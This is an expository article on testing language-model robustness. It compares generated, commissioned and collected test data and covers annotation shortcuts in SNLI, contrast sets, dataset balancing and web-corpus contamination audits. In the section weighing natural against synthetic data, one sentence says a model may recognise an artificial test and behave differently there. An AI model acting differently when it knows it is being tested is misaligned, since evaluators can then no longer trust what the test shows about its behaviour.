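# Generated versus naturally collected data for testing the robustness of language models

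## What a robustness test measures and where its data come from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Researchers usually judge one with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and score it by the percentage it gets right. A robustness test measures whether the model still performs as well when the input changes in ways it should be able to handle. For example, a user might misspell a word, write in dialect, or ask about a delayed flight when the benchmark question was about a book. Researchers disagree about where to get these changed inputs. They can gather text that people wrote for their own reasons, or they can have a program or another language model generate text for the test.

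### Two scores and the difference between them

Robustness is measured by how much a model's accuracy drops between a reference set and a changed set. If a model answers 90% of the items correctly in the reference set and 78% in the changed set, the drop is 12 points. A model that scores 40% on both sets has a drop of zero. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of the same problem in image recognition, explicitly states that a very poor model still counts as robust if it is equally poor on both sets. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

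Definitions of robustness differ on what may change between the two sets. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as how little a model's answers change across versions of the input with the same meaning. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey of natural language processing (NLP), uses a definition that also covers text from a different source, with its own dialects, speakers and grammar errors.

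A practical advantage of rewording is that every changed item has an original to compare it with. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a framework for making small controlled changes to existing test items, relies on this pairing. For most tasks, it counts an item against the model whenever the model gets only one of the two versions right. Suppose the example above involved 100 paired items. After the rewording, the model might have lost 12 correct answers and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 8. Accuracy drops by 12 points in both cases, but the FLUKE score is 12 in the first and 28 in the second. Otmakhova and colleagues count the gains because a model that gets an item right only after a rewording still depends on the wording.

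When the two sets contain different texts, a drop may only mean that the second set is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, make this point with a thought experiment that carries over to the numbers here. Suppose the same model, after training on material like the changed set, would score only 80% there. Then 10 of the 12 points come from the difficulty of the material, and only 2 from the model's failure to carry its skill across. They call the 12 points the source drop and the 2 points the target drop. In general:

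source drop = target drop + (in-domain score on the reference material − in-domain score on the changed material)

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains (bodies of text that differ in topic, genre or style) on 21 models. They found that a large source drop, the fall in a model's score from its training domain to a new one, often occurred because the new domain was harder. The target drop compares the model's score on the new domain with that of a model trained there, so it needs labelled training data from that domain, which testers may not have. Calderon and colleagues report that most studies give only the source drop.

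A different correction compares the model with other models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) recommends that robustness metrics control for baseline accuracy. *Effective robustness* does this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on changed data exceeds what its accuracy on standard data would predict. If models that score 90% on the reference set typically score 78% on the changed set, a model that scores 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of 5 points. The model in the running example has an effective robustness of zero, which means its accuracy on the changed set is typical of models with the same accuracy on the reference set.

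### What can lie behind a drop

*Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the kind of data a model learned from, or usually faces in tests, and the kind it now meets. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the formal version. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits into two factors:

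p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Under covariate shift, only p(x) changes. The texts are of a new kind, but the task is the same. Under label shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same words require a different answer. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but can be praise in a mascara review. A tester who mistakes label shift for covariate shift will penalize a model for giving an answer that used to be right.

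Either diagnosis requires some knowledge of the training data, which are not public for many large language models. Testers then assume a shift without checking for it. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers and found enough of these cases to create a separate category for them, "assumed shift".

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset without requiring the skill that the dataset is meant to test. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it, a "not" in the second sentence can be enough to predict a contradiction. A model that has learned this shortcut scores well on the reference set but lower on any changed set where the pattern is absent.

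*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. It can distort a robustness test in two directions. If only the reference items have leaked, the score on them is too high and the drop overstates the model's fragility. If both sets have leaked, the drop can disappear.

A *slice* is the subset of test items that share a property, such as containing a negation. Slices matter because an average can hide which items account for a drop in score. If one item in five contains a negation, a 12-point overall drop could come from a 52-point drop on the negated items and a 2-point drop on the rest.

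A *contrast set* tests one property closely by grouping a test item with minimally edited versions, at least one of which has a different correct answer. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) gives an example from CondaQA, a set of questions about negation in Wikipedia passages. In the original passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and an automobile. In the edited passage, he loses the guitar too. Both passages come with the question "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" To answer yes to the first and no to the second, a model must follow what the exception covers. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, answered 72.4% of the original CondaQA questions correctly, but it got every version right in only 45.9% of the bundles of original and edited passages. People scored 91.9% and 81.6% on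 the same two measures.

*Validity* is whether an item is well formed, correctly answered and about the skill it is meant to test. Gill and colleagues judge it by whether an item follows the guidelines given to the dataset's original annotators. They hold that flawed generated data may still improve a model in training but are unacceptable in a benchmark. Their view of benchmarks is right for robustness tests, because if 12 of 100 edited items carry the wrong answer, a flawless model will show a 12-point drop that looks the same in the score as real fragility.

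### Collected, commissioned and generated items

*Collected* data are texts that were written for other reasons and that researchers gathered from the web, archives or usage logs. Calderon and colleagues use Reddit posts that come with a "TL;DR" summary. The post is the input and the summary is the answer, and neither was written for a test. Text with a usable answer attached is rare, though, and questions from real use have often been few. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) surveyed the question-answering datasets of the time and listed one drawn from search-engine logs, WikiQA, with 3,047 questions.

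SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) is the standard example of *commissioned* data, test items that people wrote for the purpose. Crowdworkers, hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, were paid to write a hundred thousand questions about passages of text. For a passage explaining that precipitation falls under gravity, one crowdworker wrote "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity" as the answer.

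The workers' instructions and tools shaped the questions they wrote. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. They paid workers in the United States and Canada $9 an hour and asked them to spend about four minutes writing up to five questions on each paragraph. They also disabled copying and pasting in the interface, urged workers to avoid the paragraph's own wording and encouraged hard questions. The workers wrote 107,785 questions with the answers in front of them, which people typing questions into a search engine normally don't have.

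*Generated* data come from a program or a model, and the two sources differ in how the right answer is established. *Rule-generated* items come from templates, grammars or programs. A short program can draw two lists of words, such as "lamp, river, coat" and "coat, stone, lamp", and ask which words appear in both. Because the program built the lists, it can record the answer, "lamp" and "coat", and it can produce a million more such items without a person reading any of them.

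*Model-written* items come from prompting a language model, and their answers need checking. In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite existing test sentences. One of their simplified examples turns "They were afraid of the robots" into "They were seldom afraid of the robots". The new sentence is fluent, but whether the correct answer stays the same depends on the task. For the classification tasks, they therefore had four human annotators check each rewritten item in two stages. The annotators first judged whether the edit was the intended one and still read naturally, then chose the correct answer without seeing the old one. For most kinds of edit, between 70% and 90% of items passed the first stage. The second stage removed items whose answer had become ambiguous.

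A single item can mix these sources. In SQuAD, for example, the passages are collected and the questions are commissioned. In another common format, a rule turns a collected news summary into a question by blanking out a name, and the model has to restore the name. Rajpurkar and colleagues call such datasets "semi-synthetic". Model-written edits of older benchmarks, as in FLUKE, inherit whatever the older items contained.

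The mixture matters because researchers sometimes call crowdsourced text "natural". The benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built to study natural shifts includes SQuAD questions, sorted by topic into domains such as history and science. It also includes MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair. Hupkes and colleagues also list MultiNLI under naturally occurring shifts, although they describe in the same review how crowdsourcing left it full of exploitable patterns. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) uses "natural" for any data without synthetic or adversarial perturbations, regardless of why people wrote it.

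Calling the shift in these studies "natural" is defensible because no experimenter engineered the difference between questions about history and questions about science. But both groups of questions came from the same paid task, so a model that handles the move from one to the other has not yet been tested on questions from the public. Many datasets labelled "natural" have the same limitation, and evidence from them supports claims about changes of topic or genre better than claims about real use.

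### Control against realism

Hupkes and colleagues rank the sources of a shift between two datasets by how much control they give the experimenter. An experimenter who uses two existing corpora controls neither the texts nor how they are divided. Deliberately splitting one corpus, for example by putting all the long sentences in the test set, gives control over the division. Generating one of the two sets gives control over its contents, and generating both gives full control. They conclude that generated data are "often the most precise way" to measure a specific aspect of generalisation.

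The case for generated tests rests largely on how poorly the composition of natural data is known. Suppose the 12-point drop appeared when a model moved from book reviews to airline reviews. The two collections may differ in vocabulary, length, sarcasm and the share of complaints, and probably in other respects that nobody recorded. The tester therefore cannot tell which difference caused the drop, or whether a shortcut in the first collection had inflated the earlier score. A generator can change one property and hold the rest constant. It can also make new items after a model's training has ended, which reduces the risk of contamination. *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets* gives the leakage of test data as a main reason for generating tests.

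Defenders of natural data reply that precision about an artificial case may be worth little, because generated text is unlike the text models receive in use, and a failure on it may never matter in practice. Calderon and colleagues accept that "challenge sets", collections of synthetic or specially selected hard items, help with diagnosis, but find that they tend to overstate how badly models cope with new domains. That finding rests partly on the commissioned data described above. Good results on synthetic data can also mislead. The 2020 study of image classifiers found that techniques which protected models against synthetic perturbations gave little or no consistent improvement on shifts arising from real data. Blurring a photograph is very different from paraphrasing a sentence, so this result suggests a similar risk for language models but doesn't establish it. A model may also recognise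 an artificial test as a test and behave differently there.

Generated test items can also be fluent. Otmakhova and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and found them generally more brittle to fluent changes of syntax, style and especially negation than to corruptions such as flipped letters. Ordinary writers make such fluent changes all the time, but generated items can't be used to measure how often they make them or in what combinations.

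Much of the disagreement arises because testers use scores for different purposes. To estimate how often a model will fail its users, a tester needs items in the proportions in which users produce them, which neither templates nor paid crowdworkers supply. To explain a failure, a tester needs items that differ in one known respect, which collected text seldom offers. To choose between two models, a tester only needs a test that has good *ranking agreement* with real use, meaning that the models rank in the same order in both, even if every score is off by ten points.

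A third position is to use generated items to find a weakness and natural items to confirm that it matters. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) credits CheckList, a suite of behavioural tests from 2020, with locating basic linguistic shortcomings in models that do well on standard benchmarks. The image-classification study recommends testing models that look robust on synthetic tests on natural shifts in addition to the synthetic ones. Natural confirmation is difficult when the weakness involves something rare. If double negatives turn up in one review in a thousand, a tester who wants 100 natural examples must search about 100,000 reviews and then label the examples found. For weaknesses of that kind, a generated test may be the only practical one.

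## Shortcuts in collected and crowdsourced test sets

A large test set can produce a precise overall score and still leave a serious weakness unnoticed. Take 10,000 items, of which 1%, or 100, contain a double negative. Suppose a model answers 92% of the other items correctly and only 60% of those 100. Its overall score is:

0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 60% = 91.7%

A model without the weakness would score 92%. The difference of 0.3 points is about one standard error, the typical amount by which a score varies depending on which items happen to be in the test. (For 10,000 items at 92%, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or 0.27 points.) An evaluator who sees only the total scores would have no reason to suspect the weakness from that difference.

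Scoring the double negatives separately reveals the problem but measures it imprecisely. With 100 items and 60% correct, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. That is clearly below 92%, but the interval is too wide to show whether a new version of the model that scores 66% has improved. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would require about 1,000 double negatives, and therefore a test set of 100,000 items if they occur at the same frequency.

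Test sets of that size are expensive. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimated that collecting ten annotations for each of 500,000 items would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, even if the annotators worked very fast. Larger test sets are also needed as models improve. A few thousand items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

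All of this assumes that the weakness lowers the model's score on the slice, but a shortcut can keep the score high. For example, a model that relies on "not" as a sign of contradiction will score well on the slice that should expose its trouble with negation, and adding more items of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set out a theory of how such shortcuts get into a dataset. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input, taken alone, carries information about the answer. With two possible answers, this means that

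p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

where xᵢ is usually the presence of a particular word. Their claim is that tests of language understanding should have this property. A film review with the word "amazing" in it is more likely than not to be favourable, but a competent reader knows that the word also turns up in negated and sarcastic sentences and doesn't decide on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort film reviews may as well use the correlation. Their objection is to counting its success as evidence of understanding.

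Human writers and annotators rarely produce data with this balance. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as selective rejection. A person draws an item from a perfectly balanced pool. If it combines "amazing" with a negative label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Of the balanced items that contain the word, half are positive and half negative, so discarding a fraction r of the negative ones raises the positive share to

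p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is zero, the share stays at 50%. Discarding one negative item in nine raises it to 53%. Gardner and colleagues use the model because it reproduces the kind of imbalance that researchers have found in real datasets. They don't claim that anyone writes test items as the model describes.

To detect an imbalance, they compare the observed share p with the balanced share p₀:

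z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and z is the distance from an even split in standard errors. If a word occurs 100 times with a 53/47 split, z is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, which a fair coin would often reach in 100 flips. If it occurs 10,000 times with the same split, z is 0.03 / 0.005 = 6, which a fair coin would reach in about one in a billion sets of 10,000 flips.

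Enlarging the sample leaves the bias unchanged, because every new item comes from the same process and the expected split stays at 53/47. The random scatter around that split shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough items the imbalance becomes reliable. A model in training will pick up any regularity that reliably reduces its errors. If the test items come from the same process, the regularity holds there too, and using it raises the model's score.

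A single word that predicts the right answer 53% of the time is a weak cue, but a sentence contains many words, and weak cues can add up. A majority vote of 25 independent cues of that strength would be right about 62% of the time. Real words aren't independent of one another, so the gain in practice would differ.

Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a crowdsourced dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Because they were testing 28,000 words at once, they set a strict threshold of about z = 5. In a two-label dataset, a word with a 53/47 split would need to occur roughly 7,000 times to cross it. Even so, far more words crossed the threshold than earlier methods would have flagged. Those methods ranked words by how strongly they leaned towards one label, which favoured extreme cases such as "nobody". The new test also caught common words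 with a slight lean. For the label "neutral", the two words with the strongest evidence of a lean were "for" and "to".

Gardner and colleagues then tested whether a trained model had learned these associations between words and labels by giving it single-word inputs. The 50 words most strongly associated with a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points compared with the 50 words least associated with it. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2 points. They think the smaller size explains this, which would fit their theory. But they used a different model for RTE, which could also explain the smaller difference, and they concede that single-word inputs may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

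Hiring more annotators removes only part of the bias. One person's habits can cancel out another's, but habits the annotators share remain. An example in the instructions can give the same habit to everyone who reads it.

### Answering with half of the input missing

Experiments from 2018 had already shown how much such cues could help a model. For SNLI, crowdworkers saw a photo caption, called the premise, and had to write three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Without the caption, a model should only be able to guess a hypothesis's label.

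In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, the later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most frequent label.

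The cues came from the workers' methods for writing quickly. To write a true sentence, they used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or an adjective that the caption neither supported nor ruled out. To contradict a caption, they used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that the people in it were sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

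Even a hypothesis's length helped predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. The individual words most strongly associated with a label were rare. None of the top five for contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than about 3% of contradictions, so deleting a few such words would not have repaired the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. They tested three leading models of the time on both parts, giving them both sentences. The best model scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated the models, which is fair, though 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model must have been using the premise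 too. The hard subset is also a biased sample, because the cues in many of its items point to the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if a dataset contains only such items, "no" becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction, which is a new shortcut.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of experiment on ten datasets with a small neural network. The network beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%. Another of the six was SPR, which a program built by putting existing linguistic annotations into sentence templates. The network scored 86.6% on SPR without the premise, higher than the best published result with both sentences, 80.6%. Template-generated items can therefore contain shortcuts as strong as those in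 human writing.

Poliak and colleagues found no clear relation between how a dataset was made and whether their model could exploit it, but their results do line up with dataset size. The four datasets on which the model gained nothing are the smallest, with at most about 10,000 pairs each, and the other six all have about 25,000 or more. The theory of Gardner and colleagues predicts this pattern and implies that the four small datasets may contain biases that a model could not learn from so few examples. A failed partial-input experiment therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

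A successful partial-input baseline shows that a model could get the answers without using the premise, but a model given both sentences may still use both. Srikanth and Rudinger took this view in "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't" (2022), cited in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024). To find out what a model does with both sentences, a tester has to change something in them and see whether the answer changes as it should.

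### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such changes by hand to build contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its original creators, wrote the edited versions. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked as a NASA astronaut", which reverses the order. Because the edit is small, it leaves most of the cues in the original sentence in place, and a model that relies on them will give the same answer as before.

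The editors didn't look at any model's output while they worked, so that the items would not be aimed at one model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them cost between 17 and 50 hours. The researchers then tested a leading model on each dataset, after training it on that dataset's own training items. Gardner and colleagues count a contrast set as passed only if the model gets the original and every edited version right, and they call the share of sets passed its consistency. These are five of the ten results:

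| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film review: favourable or not | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | True or false statements about two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions on the numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

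Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy, because the model has to be right on every item in a set. A useful baseline is the consistency the model would have if its errors on the original and edited items were unrelated. Each IMDb set has one original and one edited review, so the baseline is about 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%. The actual consistency was 77.8%, close enough to the baseline that it adds little information to the two accuracy scores.

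The result for UD English is different. The task there is to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". If the errors on the two versions were unrelated, consistency would be about 30%, but the parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) scored 17.3%. In most cases it made the same choice in both versions, whatever noun followed "with". Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had learned which verbs and nouns tend to go with which prepositions and ignored the rest of the phrase. The same parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure. An ordinary test like that would not have revealed the fault, because such ambiguities are rare in it and expensive to annotate.

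The model may have done worse on the edited items because they were harder. To check, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions in each of four datasets. On IMDb, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Almost half of the model's drop on Quoref may therefore be due to harder items. Gardner and colleagues report no such check for the other six datasets, including DROP and UD English, which showed two of the largest drops.

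A contrast set can reveal a failure, but a good score doesn't prove that the model has the skill, because the editors can cover only a few of the possible changes to each item. The editors can also introduce biases. Suppose 53% of the reviews containing a word are positive, and every edit reverses the label but keeps the word. Then 47% of the edited reviews containing it will be positive. *Competency Problems* showed that, under simplified assumptions, edits remove such biases only if they change the label about half the time. The edits to BoolQ came close, with a median of 43%, and most of the word biases disappeared from the edited questions. The IMDb edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals. Scoring by consistency reduces the effect of these biases, because a rule based on a word that appears in both versions can't get both right when their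 labels differ.

### Results with newer models

The models of 2018 to 2020 learned each task from thousands of training items, written by the same workers under the same instructions as the test items. Current language models usually answer from a prompt with few or no examples, so they have less opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks this way, though their training text may have included the dataset.

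*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapted the partial-input method to multiple-choice tests by showing the model the answer options without the question. A score well above that of always choosing the most frequent option suggests that the options contain cues. Models trained on older datasets can also still learn the cues in them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction in SNLI, eight years after the first reports. Having a model write the hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

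Some newer models do better on the contrast sets for DROP, but a large gap remains between their scores on the original questions and their consistency. Gill and colleagues found that o3-mini scored 84.3 on the original questions and was consistent on 53.5% of the sets, compared with 79.9 and 39.0% for the model that Gardner and colleagues tested in 2020. The comparison is approximate because the two studies selected their original questions differently. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reached only 70.9 and 35.5%, no better than the specialised 2020 model. Gill and colleagues give no human consistency score for DROP, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the edited items.

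*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap by giving models logic questions and reformulated versions of them. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown a difference between them. But GPT-5.4 was consistent across all versions of a question in 86.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in only 60.3%.

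The weaknesses were concentrated in certain kinds of question. Changing a sentence from active to passive caused most models little trouble, but questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") accounted for most of GPT-5.4's failures in its extended reasoning mode. Its overall consistency stayed at 86.6% in that mode and would have been 97.7% without those questions. The model may have real difficulty with quantifiers, or those items may be faulty, and someone would have to read them to find out. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini much more, raising its consistency to 85.4%.

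Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) replaced logical operators in reasoning problems without changing their meaning. Total accuracy barely changed in most configurations, but many individual answers did, some from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

None of these studies shows that a current model fails because of the word cues found in SNLI. A model can be inconsistent for other reasons, such as weak logical reasoning. Like the earlier work, though, the studies do show that accuracy on the original items overstates how reliably a model handles small changes to them.

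### Which correlations are spurious

The theory of competency problems treats every correlation between a single word and the answer as spurious, meaning that the correlation is useful in the dataset but unreliable in general. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argued that this definition is too broad. He used a small artificial grammar that produces restaurant comments such as "the pizza was delicious", each labelled as favourable or not.

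If the people who wrote the comments like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" will predict a favourable comment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a comment doesn't change how favourable it is, so Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to that word. The correlation is spurious in the sense that matters for robustness, because a model that relies on it will fail on comments by people with different tastes.

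"Delicious" predicts a favourable comment because people don't often praise food by denying that it was bad, not because annotators took a shortcut. Suppose nine in ten satisfied customers write sentences like "it was delicious" and the tenth writes "it wasn't disappointing", while unsatisfied customers write "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't delicious" in the same proportions. If the two groups are the same size, 90% of comments containing "delicious" are favourable. Half of all comments would have to contain a negation for neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the label. Even then, the label would still depend on the adjective, because replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

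Eisenstein concludes that a spurious feature must correlate with the label, but that not every feature that does so is spurious. Someone who understands the task has to decide which correlations are a threat. *Competency Problems* itself contains an example that supports him. When Gardner and colleagues applied their test to phrase attachment, it flagged the pair "have" and "of". They note that this isn't a flaw in the data, because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in modern English.

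*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A model has to combine features of the second kind with the rest of the sentence rather than ignore them.

In robustness tests, Eisenstein's distinction determines what a changed item should look like. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of the dish, and the model's answer should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that ought to reverse the answer, such as adding "not". The statistical test can help the tester choose which words to examine, but not which of the two changes to make.

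Negation in SNLI, the example that started much of this research, is still hard to classify. Adding "not" to a sentence can create a contradiction, so the answer isn't invariant to it, and in this respect the word is more like "delicious" than "pizza". Eisenstein admits that neither his criterion nor that of Gardner and colleagues singles out negation as suspicious. However, the 2021 survey reports that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced pairs but not in text written under more natural conditions, so the correlation is likely to fail outside crowdsourced data.

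### Balancing and adversarial construction

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argued that unwanted correlations can't be fully fixed by balancing the data, which means adding or removing items until a word no longer predicts the answer. They give an example training set with four items: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

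The next step would be to balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. If the balancing extends to combinations as long as the longest text in the dataset, nothing remains that could predict the answer, and no model can learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would be useful. They also doubt that such balancing would be desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. A reader assumes that someone who received a gift was pleased, unless told otherwise, and a model trained on fully balanced data could not learn that assumption.

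Much of this argument concerns training data. A test set doesn't need to teach a model anything, so balancing its single words and word pairs does less harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building larger test sets in place of large training sets. But a balanced test set no longer contains words in their usual proportions, and estimating failures in ordinary use requires those proportions.

Dataset makers can go further with adversarial filtering, in which they run a model on candidate items and keep the ones it gets wrong. The resulting tests are difficult at first, but newer models soon do well on them. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense published in 2019, the first models tested scored 47% and a newer model had reached 93% by 2021.

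Bowman and Dahl object that an adversarially filtered test may be difficult and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate items and the filtering model fails on 100 of them. Those 100 become the benchmark. A second model that also fails on 100 items, but on a different 100, will get a perfect score, although it is no better than the first. Filtering also removes the items the first model could already handle. If that model handled simple negation well, few negation items remain, and testers can't use the benchmark to detect that a later model has lost the skill. Gill and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl for doubts about the "naturalness" of adversarial data, but Bowman and Dahl's objection is about coverage and diversity. That objection is more specific and easier to check, because a tester can count the items of each kind before and after filtering.

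They do see a use for tests that experts write to expose particular faults. Like CheckList, the template-based suite HANS (2019) showed that models with top benchmark scores failed on simple sentences. But experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study, which makes their items a poor basis for a general benchmark.

Bowman and Dahl are drawn to text that nobody wrote for a test because it avoids the habits of paid writers. But they point out that tasks with two related texts, such as natural language inference, rarely have a natural source. Where real questions exist, as in search logs, people ask what they think the product can answer. Success on tasks that can use any text, such as filling in a missing word, often depends more on knowing facts about the world than on understanding the sentence.

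## Audits of web corpora and of benchmarks drawn from them

Naturally collected text does not reflect the habits of writers paid to produce test items, but a language model may have been trained on it. Developers train models largely on web pages, and many benchmarks come from the web or end up there. Most developers keep their training corpora private, so researchers have searched public ones, and their findings are only indirect evidence about the private ones.

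### What the searches found

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of about 365 million English web pages. Its makers took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered out text that didn't look like natural English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4 for the test items of well-known datasets. They counted only matches that were exact apart from capitalization and punctuation.

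For tasks such as summarising an article, Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the target texts, meaning the outputs a model is supposed to produce. The lowest and highest match rates both came from TIFU, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, where C4 contained 1.87% of the long summaries and 24.88% of the short ones. Short texts are more likely to match by coincidence, but Dodge and colleagues report that the matching summaries in XSum, a news dataset with a rate of 15.49%, were not trivial sentences.

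For other tasks, the audit covered only the inputs, without the answers. The share found in C4 ranged from 1.8% for the questions in QNLI to 53.6% for the sentences, so both extremes again come from one dataset. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. Its material comes from SQuAD, for which the sentences were collected and the questions were commissioned, so the collected half leaked far more. A model gains much less from having read the Wikipedia sentence before than from having read the question together with its answer.

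One of the corpus's filters deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist of "bad" words, which removed about 30 million pages. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to assign each page to a dialect of English. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 0.07% of the pages were in African American English, 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English and 97.8% in White-aligned English.

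The blocklist explains only a small part of that imbalance. Judging by the removal rate, African American English would have made up about 0.11% of the pages without the blocklist. The rest must come from the other filters, the crawl itself or the classifier, which was trained on tweets and may miss the dialect in longer, edited text.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, extended this kind of audit to ten corpora. They found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, were duplicates. This figure counts every copy, including the one that deduplication would keep. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion documents belong to 342 million groups of identical texts, so keeping one from each group would remove about 39% of the corpus. Many of the most frequent duplicates are website boilerplate. One notice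 about registering to log in appears 1.8 million times in OSCAR, another web corpus.

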